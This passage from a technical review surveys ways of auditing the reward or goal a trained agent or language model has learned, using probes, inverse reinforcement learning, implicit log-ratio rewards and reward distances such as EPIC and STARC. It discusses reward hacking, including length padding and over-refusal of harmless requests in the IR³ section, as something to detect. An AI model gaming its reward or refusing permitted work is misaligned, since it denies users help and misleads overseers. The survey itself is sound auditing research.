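The value neurons could encode a prediction of success even if success is not the model's goal. For example, a model whose goal is to answer incorrectly may still have activations that predict whether its answer will be correct. A low reading would then mean that its plan is working, but the probe would look the same as in a model whose goal is to answer correctly.

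The damage from zeroing the neurons also doesn't show whether they encode the model's goal or track how well its reasoning is going. Accuracy could fall because the model lost its goal and competently did something else, or because it lost track of its progress and failed at the same task. As a next step, Xu and colleagues propose steering the neurons, which means pushing their activations in a chosen direction.

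They also found that many value neurons predate reinforcement learning. When they compared a base model with a version trained on automatically checked answers, 28% of the neurons in the top 1% of either model were in the top 1% of both, against 0.5% expected by chance. Because much of the machinery for forecasting correctness existed before that training, finding such a forecast in a model is weak evidence about the reward it was later trained on.

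Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, used a reward they controlled to train language models to move through mazes made of emoji. One emoji gave a positive reward and another a negative one. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, reports that ordinary path tiles gave a small penalty per step. Han and colleagues compared the activations for choices that led to each kind of tile to get one vector for reward and one for punishment.

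According to *How's it going?*, Han's summary of the work, the effects were the same when the emoji swapped roles, so the vectors reflect the reward rather than the emoji. Adding the vectors to a model's activations on unrelated tasks changed its confidence, its refusals and how often it backtracked, even in a copy of the model that had never trained on the maze. The reward vector was also more active on correct answers to maths and general-knowledge questions. Han and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning uses an existing estimate of how well things are going for the model's goals.

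Such an estimate would not identify the agent's goals. Han sees no clear sign that the trained model "likes" the rewarded emoji outside the maze, though nobody has studied this rigorously. When a reader asked whether the vectors also follow the total reward of a whole path, Han didn't know. Shaping would make that question important. On the step to a rewarded tile, the immediate reward and the expected return are both high, so the vector could reflect either. If the designers gave the reward in instalments along the way, the last step could have no reward, and comparing its vector with the one from the original maze would help separate reward from value.

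Williams objects more broadly that the states might be preferences, judgements of value or part of a role the model is playing, and that existing experiments do not adequately distinguish these from functional versions of pleasure and displeasure.

### Goals that a prompt supplies

Other researchers probe for the goal itself. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and asked it to walk to a goal square. A probe took the model's activations and the coordinates of a cell, and predicted whether the cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. By running the probe on every cell, the researchers could draw the map that the activations contained.

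A two-layer probe classified about 70% of cells correctly. Its accuracy reached 75.7% on 11-by-11 grids, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The decoded maps were blurred, with several cells marked as the goal, but the best guess was on average less than two steps from the actual goal, even on the largest grids.

Arghal and colleagues next tested whether the agent's moves were optimal on its decoded map. On average, 82.5% were. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded one, which suggests that many errors came from a faulty map rather than from the agent not pursuing the goal. Some of these matches could be luck, because the figure was 88.4% in grids with few walls, where several moves are often equally good, and 37.4% in mazes without loops, where usually only one is.

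Unlike value, the goal's location stays the same whatever potential the designer uses, which gives a location probe an advantage over a value probe. But the experimenter has to know what the goal is before training the probe, and here the prompt supplies both the goal and its position. Finding the location in the activations also doesn't show that the agent is seeking that square, since an agent avoiding it would need to know where it was too. Arghal and colleagues also probe for distance to the goal, but this brings back the problem with V and Φ, because in a grid where only the goal gives a reward, the optimal value depends only on distance, and distance is also a standard potential.

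The interventions replaced the model's activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's choices only when done in all layers at once, at the tokens for the grid or just before the answer. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the tokens where the probes could read the map, had no effect.

The agent was also drawn to keys it did not need. In grids with a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. When two routes were equally short and only one had a key, it took the one with the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games. An auditor might instead suspect a shaping bonus for keys, as with the maze agent that collected more keys than it had chests to open. A probe that reports only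 the position of the goal square would miss this attraction to keys.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, obtained stronger evidence from interventions. They gave a coding model lists of two to four small tasks, such as checking whether a list of words contains a palindrome. To find where the model encodes its next task, they copied the outputs of attention heads, the components that fetch information from earlier tokens, from a run in one programming language into a run on a different task in another language. They searched for a small set of heads whose copied outputs made the model begin the first run's task in the second run's language. Their main set has 122 heads.

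They could read the next task from these heads by copying the outputs into a separate run of the model and asking it what operation was being performed. Its answer matched what the model did next about 60% of the time when the outputs came from the end of the previous line of code, and over 90% of the time when they came from three tokens before the task's code began. Copying the outputs from a Python program into a C++ one made the model start the same task in up to 96% of cases. Another language model judged the matches and accepted partial ones.

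The 122 heads are sufficient but not necessary for carrying out the next task. When Sen Sharma and colleagues hid the task description from all the other heads in the upper layers, the model could still usually carry out the task. Hiding it from only the 122 heads had little effect, and performance dropped sharply only when they hid it from 250 heads.

These experiments show that a model can hold an abstract plan that controls what it does next. But the plan comes from the user's list, and each item is a step toward a finished program. The heads encode that the model is about to check for palindromes, but not whether that check was a goal in itself under the training reward or only a step toward one. A model trained with a bonus for each finished step could plausibly have the same heads as one trained with a reward for the whole program.

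### State probes with and without shaping

Unlike the other probe studies, Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, varied the shaping of the training reward. The study's probes look for the task's state, not for value or a goal. Each task is a hidden automaton, a simple machine that moves between a few states as symbols arrive. In the parity task, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. On each step the agent chooses the symbol with probability 0.5, and otherwise the symbol is random. The agent sees the symbols but not the state, and gets a reward of 1 only if the final number of 1s is even.

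Because the automaton is known, Allchin can calculate the best possible success rate and score agents as a fraction of it. Random play scores 0.67 on parity. Separately, a linear probe predicts the state from the agent's activations. The "probe gap" is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state.

An agent can learn the state without earning high reward. In a task where the last four symbols had to be 1000, the probe gap was +0.62, but the agent reached only 41% of the best success rate. High reward without the learned state was rare. Allchin trained agents on 153 new automata. The agents failed to learn the state well in 106 of them, and still reached 85% of the best success rate in only 2 of those 106.

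The agent doesn't always use a state that can be read from its activations. In a similar task, Allchin edited the activations to match a different automaton state. Across five training runs, the agent switched to the action that suited the new state in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits of the same size.

In a trial with language models, before any training on a task with seven states, a probe on a 3-billion-parameter model identified the state with 87% accuracy (chance was 14%). In one run, reward later collapsed to 6% of the optimum, but the probe still scored 78%. Researchers therefore need to compare a probe's results after training with its results before training, as with the value neurons that Xu and colleagues found in a base model.

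For the shaping experiment, Allchin used the optimal value as the potential, on parity and on a task that tracks a binary number's remainder after division by 3. With reward only at the end, two training algorithms and two ways of assigning credit gave a range of probe gaps:

| Training | Probe gap, parity | Probe gap, remainder task |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only at the end | +0.01 to +0.20 | +0.02 to +0.34 |
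| With potential-based shaping | +0.30 | +0.35 |
| With an extra loss for predicting the state | +0.28 | +0.36 |

Shaping made the state about as readable as training the network directly to predict it did. Allchin explains that shaping supplies credit directly. When reward comes only at the end, a single random symbol later in the sequence makes even and odd equally likely, so the outcome carries no information about an earlier choice.

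This explanation fits the remainder task better than parity. While at least one symbol remains, the best success rate in parity is 0.75 from either state, because the agent controls the last symbol half the time and otherwise wins by luck half the time. If the potential was this success rate, it differed between even and odd only at the very end, so shaping did not favor either state before then. In that case, the larger probe gap on parity must have some other cause, such as a less noisy learning signal.

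The same calculation shows that state probes and value probes can give very different results. An agent needs the state to play parity perfectly, but both states have equal value until the end, so even a perfect value probe couldn't tell them apart. In the remainder task, the unshaped values differ between states. But with Φ = V, no discounting and a potential of 0 at the end, an optimal agent's shaped value is 0 in every state. A probe for the shaped value would then have no variation to detect, even though shaping brought the state probe close to its best result in the same task.

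## Inverse reinforcement learning applied to trained models

Probing a model requires access to its activations, and the experimenter has to decide what to look for. An IRL audit infers a reward from the model's outputs and compares it with the reward the designers meant the model to learn. Researchers usually run these audits on models they have trained themselves, as Bou and colleagues did with a model they had trained to be less toxic.

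Auditors can get some evidence from language models that they usually can't get from game agents. Reinforcement learning starts from a language model that already writes fluent text, so an auditor who has the model from before and after this training can see what changed.

### The log ratio as a reward

Designers who train a language model on human feedback usually include a penalty for departing from a reference model, which is normally the same model before this training. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) for the reference model's probability. Training then maximises the average of

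r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where β now stands for the strength of the penalty. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

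*LaSeR* (2025) gives this formula and notes that earlier researchers used the log ratio, or "implicit reward", to analyse how alignment training changes behaviour.

The last term is the same for every answer to one prompt but differs between prompts. Suppose correct answers have a reward of 1, wrong ones have 0, and β is 1. If the reference model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, the trained model's log ratio for a correct answer is 0.98. If the reference model is right 99% of the time, the log ratio is only 0.01. Someone who compared these two numbers would conclude that correct answers to hard questions have a much higher reward than correct answers to easy ones, although both have a reward of 1. Only the difference in log ratio between a correct and a wrong answer to the same question, which is 1 for both questions, can be read as a difference in reward.

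A high log ratio also doesn't mean that the model will often give the answer. With these rewards, training can multiply an answer's probability by at most 2.7, so a one-in-a-million answer remains very rare. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained a small model's log ratio to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. The log ratio ranked valid routes above invalid ones 99.3% of the time on new graphs, but the model couldn't produce a single valid route.

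The formula assumes that training reached the best policy for the penalised reward. Even if it did, the formula measures only what training changed. If the reference model already flattered its users and training neither encouraged nor discouraged this, the log ratio would not reflect the flattery, although flattery might be a large part of the behavioural objective.

### Token scores are advantages

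A language model writes one token at a time, so the log ratio of an answer is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. It is tempting to read these as rewards too, which would show what the model wants word by word. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, work out what they are. Let the state s be the text so far and the action a be the next token. For the best policy,

β log[π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

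V is the model's expected future reward minus future penalties, and it is 0 once the answer is finished. There is no discounting and the chosen token is always the one added, so the right-hand side is the advantage, which is the reward shaped with Φ = V.

Adding up the token scores cancels every value except the prompt's. The total is the answer's reward minus V(prompt), where V(prompt) is the β log Z(x) term in the whole-answer formula. Shaping therefore distorts the scores of individual tokens but not the comparison between two complete answers to the same prompt.

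Suppose a model solves a problem by choosing method A or B and then writing a result. The reference model chooses each method half the time, and gets the right result 90% of the time with A and 10% with B. The only reward is 1 for a right result, and β is 1. The best policy then has these scores:

| Answer | Reward | Score for choosing the method | Score for the result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
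| A, right | 1 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| A, wrong | 0 | 0.31 | −0.93 | −0.62 |
| B, right | 1 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| B, wrong | 0 | −0.46 | −0.16 | −0.62 |

In the first row, choosing method A scores over four times as much as getting the right result, although the method itself earned no reward. This is because the model has already collected most of the expected reward by the time it writes the result, like the instalment agent in the hallway. The scores therefore make the method seem like a goal in itself.

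Potential-based shaping doesn't affect comparisons of complete answers, so people's choices don't show whether the method or the result was rewarded. The log ratio always gives the reward shaped with V, whichever version the designers intended.

Token scores can still help find mistakes, because the advantage falls where an answer gets worse. Rafailov and colleagues trained a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the log ratio to people's choices without a separate reward model. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary to 250k and the job to a management position. The token scores changed mostly at the two errors. Rafailov and colleagues describe this evidence as qualitative and call for larger studies.

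It is easy to misread the sign of a score. Rafailov and colleagues show that the log ratio, averaged over the reference model's answers, is negative whenever the two models differ. Designers often train the reference model on the answers people preferred, so the scores of those answers tend to fall during DPO. An auditor who interpreted negative scores as dislike would wrongly conclude that DPO had taught the model to dislike the answers people prefer.

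Real token scores are also noisy. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, tracked them through DPO training and found that which tokens scored highest changed considerably between early and late checkpoints. Scores fluctuated more where the reference model was less certain of the next token (rank correlation 0.86). Earlier researchers had found suspiciously large scores on punctuation and line breaks, which Zhao and colleagues think are noise from early training and not a permanent flaw. They use the log ratio to weight each token in training, but acknowledge that, because of potential-based shaping, it is only one of many possible ways to divide the reward.

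Wording also affects the scores of complete answers. Razin and colleagues compared log-ratio rewards with ordinary reward models, which compute a score from the hidden activations, using the same data and starting models. The log-ratio rewards were less robust when the answers were paraphrased or translated, but did as well or better on new subjects such as maths and code. Raising the log ratio of one answer can lower that of another answer with the same meaning. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) treats token log ratios as a dense stand-in for a reward model. Using log ratios this way is reasonable for ranking complete answers to a prompt, but a single token's score mixes reward, expected reward and wording.

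### IR³ and the features behind reward hacking

Many auditors can collect a model's answers but not their probabilities. *IR³* describes a way to estimate the log ratio from text alone. For each prompt, it takes one answer from the trained model and four from the model before training, and teaches a separate network R to pick out the trained model's answer:

P(answer i came from the trained model) = exp(R(x, yᵢ)) / sum over all five answers of exp(R(x, yⱼ))

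The ideal network for this task outputs the log ratio of the two models' probabilities plus an arbitrary number that depends only on the prompt, which is the same unknown constant as in the formula above.

The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on five known reward models and tried to reconstruct each one. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. (The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but its results show it as the maximum.) The two rewards agreed on 84% to 88% of pairs. The researchers then trained new models on the reconstructed rewards. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the new models' answers to those of the original trained models in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference.

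To find out what the reconstructed reward depends on, they applied a sparse autoencoder to the last hidden layer of R. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. The reward is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, so it splits approximately into one contribution per feature.

They next collected answers that they knew to be reward hacking. For each feature, they computed

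hacking index = (average contribution on hacked answers − average on ordinary answers) / standard deviation on ordinary answers

and flagged features with an index above 2 that also raised the reward of hacked answers. For a model with a bias toward long answers, this gave 22 features. Descriptions written by a language model sorted them into elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. For a model that refused too often, it gave 19, including stock refusals and hedging.

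The total contribution of the flagged features separated hacked answers from others with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the original reward. Retraining with a penalty on these features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. This is good evidence that the features help cause the behaviour.

*IR³* accepts that many rewards could explain the same training, but argues that an auditor only needs one that accounts for the change in behaviour and can be broken into features, not the exact reward the designers used. This works for comparing answers to the same prompt, because potential-based shaping doesn't affect the difference between their total rewards, while a length bonus would remain and show up as a feature.

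The hacking index, however, averages over different prompts. A feature of R that responded to prompts about medicines, whatever the answer, would add the same amount to all five candidates, so the training task would not constrain its contribution. If many of the hacked answers happened to be about medicines, the index could flag this feature even though it had nothing to do with hacking. Comparing hacked and ordinary answers to the same prompts would avoid the problem.

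The method also needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so an auditor must already know roughly what kind of hacking to look for.

### When several rewards fit

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) carried out an early audit of this kind. They trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to be less toxic, then looked for a reward that scored the trained models' text higher than the original models' text. The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% and 89% accuracy.

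The size and sign of such a reward mean little. In their audits, toxic sentences had an average reward of +1.07 for the smaller model and −18.63 for the larger one. As with rewards fitted to people's choices, the method leaves a constant undetermined, so the positive average doesn't show that the smaller model mildly favored toxic sentences.

Joselowitz and colleagues also saved the recovered reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight did similarly well, with F1 scores (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) above 0.80, but they scored the same kinds of text quite differently. Some mainly penalised toxic sentences and others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this as a strength, because the eight rewards could represent a range of human preferences. That is hard to accept, because the model had learned from one toxicity classifier and all eight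 rewards came from a single fitting process. Separate fits might differ more, so eight in 60 is not an estimate of how common the problem is.

A better fit can even move the recovered reward further from the true one. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) gave extra weight to pairs that the recovered reward ranked wrongly or almost equally, which they identified using either true toxicity labels or the reward's own small margins. They measured the distance to the true reward with STARC, which removes differences in scale and average level. Their version runs from 0 (closest) to 2.

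| Method | F1 | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard maximum-entropy IRL | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Extra weight, pairs chosen with true labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Extra weight, pairs chosen by small margins | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The last method classifies best but is furthest from the true reward, although the paper's text lists it as the closest. Patel and colleagues argue that stricter requirements on difficult pairs leave fewer possible rewards, so they can't increase this distance. But the method assumes that the trained model's text is always the better of the two. When that text is the more toxic one, requiring it to score higher rules out the true reward.

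Bou and colleagues faced the same issue with their Bayesian audit, which returns a distribution over rewards. They compared a single fit with one that took the data in five batches, using each batch's result as the starting point for the next. Accuracy was almost the same, at 76.0% and 75.2%. The log-determinant, which measures the distribution's spread, fell from −196 to −897, and they concluded that the batches greatly reduced the ambiguity.

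That conclusion needs care because exact Bayesian updating gives the same distribution whether the data arrive in one batch or five. If both fits used all the data, the extra certainty must come from the method's approximations. The distribution also covers only weights on a fixed list of features, so it can't represent uncertainty about anything missing from the list.

The uncertainty estimates still helped identify text for which the inferred reward was unreliable. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, the spread of the inferred reward identified the affected outputs with an AUC of about 0.87. The AUC was 0.63 to 0.70 for the average reward and little better than chance for an ordinary toxicity score.

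Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, reduced the ambiguity by allowing only a few possible goals. They asked language models what someone would say about, for example, a friend's one-star cake, and fitted psychologists' model of polite human speech to the answers. It assigns weights to being informative, being kind and appearing to balance the two. In models with a reasoning mode, the weight on information was higher than the weight on kindness. During preference training, the weights moved most in the first quarter, and the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data or the training method. An audit that looks only at the change from the starting model would therefore miss much of what determines the weights. The method would also assign these three weights to a model with a quite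 different goal, and only a poor fit could reveal that they were the wrong ones.

### Recovering a goal and training on it

Researchers often test a recovered reward by training a new agent on it. This differs from checking whether the reward identifies the goal, as *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. GRACE recovers rewards as Python programs. A language model takes recordings of an expert and of an untrained agent, and writes programs meant to give the expert's states higher rewards. GRACE keeps the best programs, and the language model revises them using the states they score badly.

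On 20 tasks in BabyAI, a grid world with balls, keys and doors, eight expert recordings per task were enough for an accuracy of 1.0 on new recordings, meaning the program gave every expert state a higher reward than every negative one. For BabyAI, only the last state of an expert's run counted as an expert state, so the test checks whether the program recognises a finished task.

Agents trained on the recovered rewards had mixed success:

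| Task | Success with the true reward | Success with the recovered reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTwoDoors | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PickupLoc | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| PlaceBetween | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| OpenMatchingDoor | 0.79 | 0.35 |

PickupLoc and PlaceBetween are hard tasks, since agents trained on the true reward did no better. The OpenMatchingDoor result is more worrying because the true reward was also sparse, yet agents trained on it succeeded 79% of the time. A program that agreed with the true reward everywhere should have done about as well. A likely explanation is that the program was wrong about states the new agent reached but the recordings didn't contain. In other environments, Sapora and colleagues added the new agent's runs to the data and revised the program, but they didn't do this for BabyAI.

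OpenTwoDoors shows the opposite problem. The first recovered reward was correct, but agents trained on it got stuck. Sapora and colleagues then showed the language model complete expert runs, with the current reward for each state, and asked for a reward that rose steadily during each run. Agents trained on the new version learned faster and performed much better. The goal hadn't changed, but the reward program now contained shaping terms, so an auditor would have to work out which lines described the goal.

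In the corridor, a reward can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose a recovered reward gives 0 for arriving in A, 0.2 for B, 0.5 for C and 1 for G. It rises steadily along the expert's path and ranks G highest, so it would score perfectly on accuracy. But staying in C forever is worth 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 and leaving is worth 1, so an agent that learns this reward well never leaves. The reward shaped with Φ = 2V would fail the accuracy test because it gives −1 for entering G, less than for any other move, yet under its best policy the agent walks straight to the exit.

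Language models can fail the training test in a similar way. Bou and colleagues trained a model on the reward from the first of their five batches, and it produced fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no toxic words but almost no content either. Rewards from the later batches reduced toxicity about as well as the true reward without producing such fragments. Patel and colleagues report a more gradual difference. About 6% of outputs were toxic after training on their recovered reward, compared with 9% with standard IRL and 4% with the true reward.

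Training a new model therefore exposes errors that a fixed set of examples misses, but it can't reveal potential-based shaping, because that leaves the best policy unchanged. The near-even comparisons for *IR³* are evidence that its rewards produce the same behaviour as the originals, but the comparisons would also be near even if the reconstruction had moved reward from the end of an answer to its opening words.

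## Methods for removing shaping from a readout

An auditor who has recovered a reward must still work out which parts of it describe the goal. In the corridor with Φ = 2V, for example, even the exact training reward has its largest penalty at the exit. An auditor who has only a learned reward must look for a version of it without the shaping, while one with the training code can subtract the shaping terms or keep them separate from the beginning.

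### Saliency maps of learned rewards

A saliency map measures how strongly a network's output responds to each part of its input. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) made such maps for learned rewards in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. They chose an easy case, training each reward network directly on the true reward for an expert's moves. In one grid world, the goal was in one of two corners, and the true reward was 1 when the agent covered the goal. The network received images from before and after each move, but the maps showed that it used almost nothing from the earlier image.

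Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned to output 1 when no goal was visible, since an agent standing on the goal hides it. They confirmed this by editing images. When they erased the goal, the output was close to 1 although the agent had reached nothing. When they put goals in both corners, the network gave about 0 for reaching one and slightly negative values elsewhere. Agents trained on the network's outputs did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. These agents would do badly only in a different environment, such as one with an object that destroys goals.

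A saliency map can't distinguish a reward change that affects the best policy from one that doesn't. Michaud and colleagues mention potential-based shaping as the well-known example of a change that doesn't. If a designer built the potential function Φ from the distance to a wall, the map would highlight the wall even though it had no effect on the best policy.

### The simplest equivalent reward

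Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, try to remove shaping from a reward before anyone inspects it. They use gradient descent to find the potential-based shaping term that turns a reward r into the simplest possible reward, r′. Every candidate for r′ has the same best policies as r. They measure simplicity either by sparsity, minimising the average of |r′| or of log(1 + |r′|), or by smoothness, minimising the average difference between the rewards for successive steps.

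They tested the method on a 10-by-10 grid with a reward of 1 in one corner. They disguised this reward with shaping based on the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, or random numbers. In all three cases, the search returned a reward close to the original. It also recovered a non-sparse reward for following a diagonal path.

Rewards learned from simulated preferences or by adversarial IRL stayed noisy after the search. The goal became somewhat easier to see in the preference-based rewards, while the adversarial IRL rewards were further from the truth. Since the search can remove potential-based shaping, Jenner and Gleave conclude that the learned rewards were not just shaped versions of the true one. In Mountain Car, the search simplified the learned rewards but left some noise, whereas hand-shaped versions of the true reward came out clean or nearly so. The remaining noise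 therefore probably reflects errors in the learning. A bonus that isn't potential-based would also survive the search, which is useful to an auditor worried that the goal has changed.

The evidence consists of plots, and nobody tested whether people name goals more accurately after seeing them. The simplest equivalent reward may also not be the intended one. Suppose the search minimises the total of |r′| over the nine cell-and-action pairs in the corridor, with Φ(G) fixed at 0. The plain reward has a total of 1, but the optimal advantages have the minimum total, 0.713, so the search would return them even though they don't single out the exit. The optimal advantages are also slightly simpler than the plain reward under the logarithmic version, at 0.669 against 0.693. With two more cells in the corridor, the penalties for wrong moves would add up to 1.13, and the |r′| version would return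 the plain reward. A large grid has many wrong moves to penalise, which may be why Jenner and Gleave didn't run into this problem.

### Distances that ignore shaping

Another approach converts every reward into a standard form, so that shaped versions of the same reward become identical. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the first distance of this kind, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). Its standard form is

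C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where the capital letters S, A and S′ stand for randomly chosen states and actions. Raising Φ(s) lowers the reward for this move out of s, but it lowers the average reward for all moves out of s by the same amount, and the formula subtracts that average. The potential of s′ cancels in a similar way.

In the corridor, suppose all four cells are equally likely and the reward formula covers every pair of cells, including jumps that the agent can't make. With Φ = 2V, the average reward is 1.47 for moves out of G, −0.53 for moves out of C and 0.11 overall. The step from C into G, which has a shaped reward of −1, becomes

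−1 + 0.9 × 1.47 − (−0.53) − 0.9 × 0.11 = 0.75

The plain reward of 1 also becomes 0.75, and under both rewards every move that doesn't enter G becomes −0.25. The exit stands out again, without anyone needing to know Φ. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the fact that a reward depending only on the next state only shifts by a constant, as the plain reward does here.

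EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between two standardised rewards over a chosen set of moves:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The EPIC distance between two rewards is 0 if they differ only by potential-based shaping, a positive scale factor or a constant, and 1 if they are exact opposites. In one 3-by-3 grid, a sparse reward and a dense one that looked different had a distance of 0. Two other rewards had a distance of 0.27. They had the same best policy when every move succeeded, but when moves could slip, the best policy under one of them took a detour to avoid a cliff.

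A distance compares two rewards, so it can't identify a goal without a reference reward. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that the true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest grouping rewards learned by different methods and trusting the larger groups, but different methods can produce the same error. An auditor who has the designer's intended objective in writing can use it as the reference. A distance of 0 would then show that the inferred reward adds nothing to the intended objective except potential-based shaping.

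A larger distance is harder to interpret. Suppose the agent gets a bonus b for entering C from B. Over the nine moves available in the corridor, the EPIC distance between this reward and the plain reward is 0.08 for b = 0.2 and 0.13 for b = 0.3. The agent walks out in the first case and loops forever in the second, but the two distances alone don't show this change in behavior.

The choice of moves also affects the measured distance. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true one except for a larger reward at a spot that agents rarely visit. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on moves from a random agent and 0.397 on a mixture of random and expert moves. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on moves unlike any in their training data, where their outputs are unreliable. But excluding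 those moves can leave few to average over. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, note that an agent limited to neighbouring cells in a 10-by-10 grid can make fewer than 400 of at least 10,000 conceivable moves. If the averages for different states cover different next states, the potentials no longer cancel. Their distance adds terms to reduce this error, and it grouped rewards inferred from the same agent more reliably than earlier distances.

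STARC, the distance that Patel and colleagues used for their language-model rewards, works within one known environment. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, recommend this standard form:

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γVπ(s′)] − Vπ(s)

Here Vπ is the value function of any fixed policy, such as acting at random. The right-hand side is that policy's advantage function, so Φ cancels as it does in an optimal agent's advantages. But a random policy's advantages can be more informative about where the goal is. In the corridor, going right has an advantage of 0 in every cell under the optimal policy, but 0.06 in A, 0.18 in B and 0.35 in C under a random one. The step into the exit has the largest advantage, whichever potential the designer used. This is not guaranteed in larger tasks, and the calculation needs the reward or a new critic, because the trained agent's critic estimates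 values for a different policy.

STARC also removes S′-redistribution, and its distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments, its correlation with the loss from optimising the wrong reward was 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. But unlike EPIC, STARC would treat the two rewards for the stuck door as identical, even though they lead to different behaviour once someone repairs the door.

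Estimates of the STARC distance can also be far too high. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a shaped version of itself. The correct distance was 0, but they estimated about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 2. They attribute the error to noise that can only raise the estimate, and note that the estimates still ranked the rewards as expected. If Patel and colleagues' estimates of 0.63 to 0.82 contain similar noise, their size is weak evidence of how wrong the rewards were.

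### Tests in a changed environment

An auditor can also check an inferred reward's predictions by changing the environment. Gleave and colleagues did this in a maze where the agent had to go round a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards in the original maze, trained new agents on each reward, and repeated the training with the wall moved.

| Reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
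|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, state only | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, state and action | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Low distances went with good returns in both mazes. The agents that adversarial IRL trained alongside its rewards had done well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, so watching them would have suggested the rewards were sound. But the new agents failed even before the wall moved, so the experiment doesn't include a reward that works in the original maze and fails only in the changed one.

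Such tests can't detect potential-based shaping, but they can expose other terms, such as the bonus of 0.2 for entering C, which makes an agent loop when it is retrained in the longer corridor. An agent trained in the short corridor and moved to the longer one without retraining might keep walking right. Retraining tests the reward, while moving a trained agent to a new environment, as Langosco and colleagues did in CoinRun, tests the agent's behavioural objective.

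### Correcting values and splitting them up

An auditor who knows Φ can add it back to the critic's values, since V = V′ + Φ. This is exact for potential-based shaping once the critic has settled, but a large potential magnifies small percentage errors. With Φ = 12V in the corridor, the critic's value for C is −11, so a 1% error is 0.11, which is more than the true difference of 0.1 between B and C. An auditor who reads advantages instead doesn't need to know Φ, because Φ cancels, but the critic still has to be accurate.

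For a bonus that isn't potential-based, the correction is the amount of bonus the agent expects to collect, which depends on its policy. Designers can have the critic learn this separately. They give it one output, or head, for each reward term, and the heads add up to the usual value. In the corridor, accurate heads would look like this:

| Added term | Task head in A, B, C | Added-term head in A, B, C | Behaviour |
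|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping with Φ = 2V | 0.81, 0.9, 1 | −1.62, −1.8, −2 | Walks to G |
| Bonus of 0.2 for entering C from B | 0.81, 0.9, 1 | 0.18, 0.2, 0 | Walks to G |
| Bonus of 0.3 for entering C from B | 0, 0, 0 | 1.42, 1.58, 1.42 | Loops between B and C |

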